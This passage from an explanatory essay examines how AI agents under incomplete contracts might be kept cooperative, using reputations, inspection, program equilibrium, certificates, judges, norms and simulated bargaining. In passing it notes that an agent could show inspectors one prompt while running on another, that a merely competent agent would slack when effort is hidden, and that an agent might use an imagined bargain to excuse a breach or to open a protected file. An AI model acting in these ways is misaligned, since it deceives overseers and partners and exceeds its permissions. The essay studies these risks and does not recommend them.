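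Language models also have trouble using reputations, as their low scores in CoopEval showed. Tewolde suggests that the models struggled to infer intentions from a list of past moves, and that they might do better if they could first agree on a norm for interpreting it. This is plausible, because their reasoning expressed uncertainty about other players far more often under reputation than under the other mechanisms.

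### Better evidence, and reading an agent's code

If someone can prove how hard an agent worked, an ordinary fine is enough to deter slacking, even if proof is only sometimes available. Suppose an inspector checks one project in ten and can always recognise careless work. An agent gains 2 by slacking, so a fine above 20 deters it. Hard work by both agents adds 1 to welfare compared with the best equilibrium under the contract, so inspection is worthwhile if each check costs less than 10. When penalties are limited, the inspector has to check more often. If an agent can lose only a deposit of 5, the inspector must check more than two projects in five, and each check must then cost less than 2.5.

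AI agents might also provide evidence in advance, by showing each other their source code. Hadfield and Koh describe Moshe Tennenholtz's idea of program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before it acts. Under a contract that enforces contributing, both firms could submit this one:

- If the other program is identical to this one, work hard.
- Otherwise, slack.

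Suppose two firms each submit a program that works hard if the other program's text is identical to its own and slacks otherwise. If the programs match, both work hard and each firm earns 10. A firm that submits anything else gets at most 7 because the other program slacks, so neither firm wants to change its program. Nobody has to verify effort afterward, because the programs determine it in advance. But the rule is brittle, since two programs that differ by one comma would both slack. Later work lets programs respond to a prediction of what the other program will do instead of its exact text.

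Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect each other's code for prosociality before they start to cooperate. Firms would then have a reason to send prosocial agents, since selfish ones would find no partners. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, prosociality was a few lines in the prompt, which would be easy to read. But an agent could show one prompt and run on another. The prompt is also only part of an agent, which runs on a language model as well. Hadfield and Koh stress that such a model consists of hundreds of billions of numbers and that how it works is still largely mysterious.

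A certificate could replace direct inspection. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University builds on Hadfield's research and proposes adapting the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. An authority would test an agent and certify that it meets some standard of behaviour, and software would confirm during the transaction that this was the agent tested. But according to the essay, today's certificate systems can't check an agent's internal behaviour or values.

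Models may also rely on such signals too readily. Tewolde reports tests in which models received a score for how similar their partner was to them. They cooperated more when the score was higher, but it made little difference whether the score came from a meaningful evaluation or was random. A worthless certificate might therefore increase cooperation about as much as a sound one.

### A judge who fills the gap

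Parties sometimes leave a contract incomplete because they expect a better-informed judge to complete it later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list this among the ordinary reasons for gaps. In the library example, firm A prefers to write features even when the library is broken, and the contract doesn't cover libraries. In a dispute, a judge can look at the library, decide what a reasonable partner should have done and penalise firm A for ignoring the problem.

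The judge can make some mistakes and still lead A to the right choice. Suppose the penalty is 10. If the library is broken, A gives up 7 by replacing it, so it will do so if it thinks the chance of a penalty for writing features is above 70%. If the library is sound, A gives up only 4 by replacing it, so it will keep writing features if it thinks the chance of a mistaken penalty is below 40%. A penalty of some size will lead A to the right choice in both states if the judge is at least 7/4 times as likely to punish writing features when the library is broken as when it is sound.

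This remedy suits events that the contract didn't mention but that someone can verify afterwards. It does little for hidden effort, because the judge can't find out whether the agents were careful, even though everyone already knows they should be.

### Law and shared norms

Most gaps in contracts never reach a judge, because people can usually predict what a judge or their community would say. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example, a person hired to carry boxes avoids breaking a vase because doing so could lead to a pay deduction, a lost job, a bad reputation or guilt. The contract therefore includes an implied term about vases that neither side wrote.

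An AI agent could assign a similar penalty to any action it predicts people would judge wrongful. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield advise against building in a fixed list of such actions, because norms depend too much on context. If the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients, the worker should break the vase when necessary, unless perhaps the vase is sacred to those patients. The agent therefore needs to be able to work out what a particular community would condemn.

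The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay calls this ability normative competence. A competent agent detects social sanctions, works out which behaviour caused them, and adjusts. The essay distinguishes this from normative compliance, which is following a community's rules even when nobody is likely to punish a violation. When effort is hidden, a merely competent agent would learn that careless code goes unpunished and slack off, but a compliant agent would work hard because its partner's community expects it. It wouldn't have to care about its partner or calculate welfare. Norms can also protect outsiders whom W leaves out, such as the firms' customers.

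Norms have gaps too. The essay uses the example of a hypothetical agent that buys from thousands of suppliers for a retailer. One supplier has won a small-claims judgment against the retailer and wants it paid before delivering the next order. Another, after several late deliveries, offers to send funds to the agent's own crypto wallet in return for a new contract. The agent should clearly refuse the second supplier's offer, but reasonable people could disagree about how soon the retailer must pay the first.

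The essay proposes Model Specification Institutions for such cases. A trade association, for example, could gather representatives to write standards, collect examples of acceptable and unacceptable conduct, and run a service that agents can consult before they act. Hard questions would go to a human jury or to a model that predicts how the jury would answer. Agents would also penalize those that break the rules by refusing to deal with them. These are plans for research, and the essay doesn't test them. It also notes that some violations are unavoidable if an agent can learn a rule only by breaking it.

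### What would the parties have agreed?

An agent that finds a gap in a contract can also ask what the parties would have agreed if they had thought of it. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes this as a general guide for AI systems. In the paper's formal version, the ideal agreement maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement.

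Take the broken library again. If A writes features, the firms get 12 and 0. If A replaces the library and B pays it an amount t, A gains t − 7 and B gains 15 − t. The product

(t − 7)(15 − t)

is largest when t is 11, which leaves each firm 4 better off. The imagined bargain therefore settles the payment as well as the action. A's agent takes a risk if it acts on only half of this bargain, because its firm loses 7 if B's agent then refuses to pay. Both agents have to reason in this way, or a judge has to apply the same test.

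Simulating a negotiation takes time and computing power, so Levine and colleagues let the agent choose among cheaper methods, such as following an established rule. The agent picks the method that maximises the expected value of

(product of the parties' gains) − (cost of the method).

Taken as an exact formula, this is flawed because the result depends on the units. With gains of 4 and 4, a method that costs 20 isn't worth using, since 4 × 4 − 20 is negative. In units half as large, the same amounts give 8 × 8 − 40, which is positive, so the method looks worthwhile. The general advice to think harder when more is at stake doesn't depend on the formula.

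Levine and colleagues tested the idea on 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file when its owner, a research collaborator, can't be reached. In half of them, the best result for everyone required breaking a common rule. Models told to follow rules gave short answers and did badly on these hard cases. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly always right but wrote the most. When the models could choose the method, they mostly used rules for the easy cases and negotiation for the hard ones, and both their accuracy and the length of their answers fell in between.

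The near-perfect score for simulated negotiation is weak evidence that it finds the right answer. Levine and colleagues wrote the answer key, and for the hard cases they defined the correct answer as the one such a negotiation would reach. The models also had nothing to gain from a wrong answer, whereas an agent under contract often does, and "you would have agreed to this" is a convenient excuse for a breach. Levine and colleagues would bar an agent from favouring its principal in ways that do others severe or permanent harm, or that stop their agents from achieving their goals. Careless work that lowers a partner's payoff by 3, as in the hidden-effort game, would probably still be allowed.
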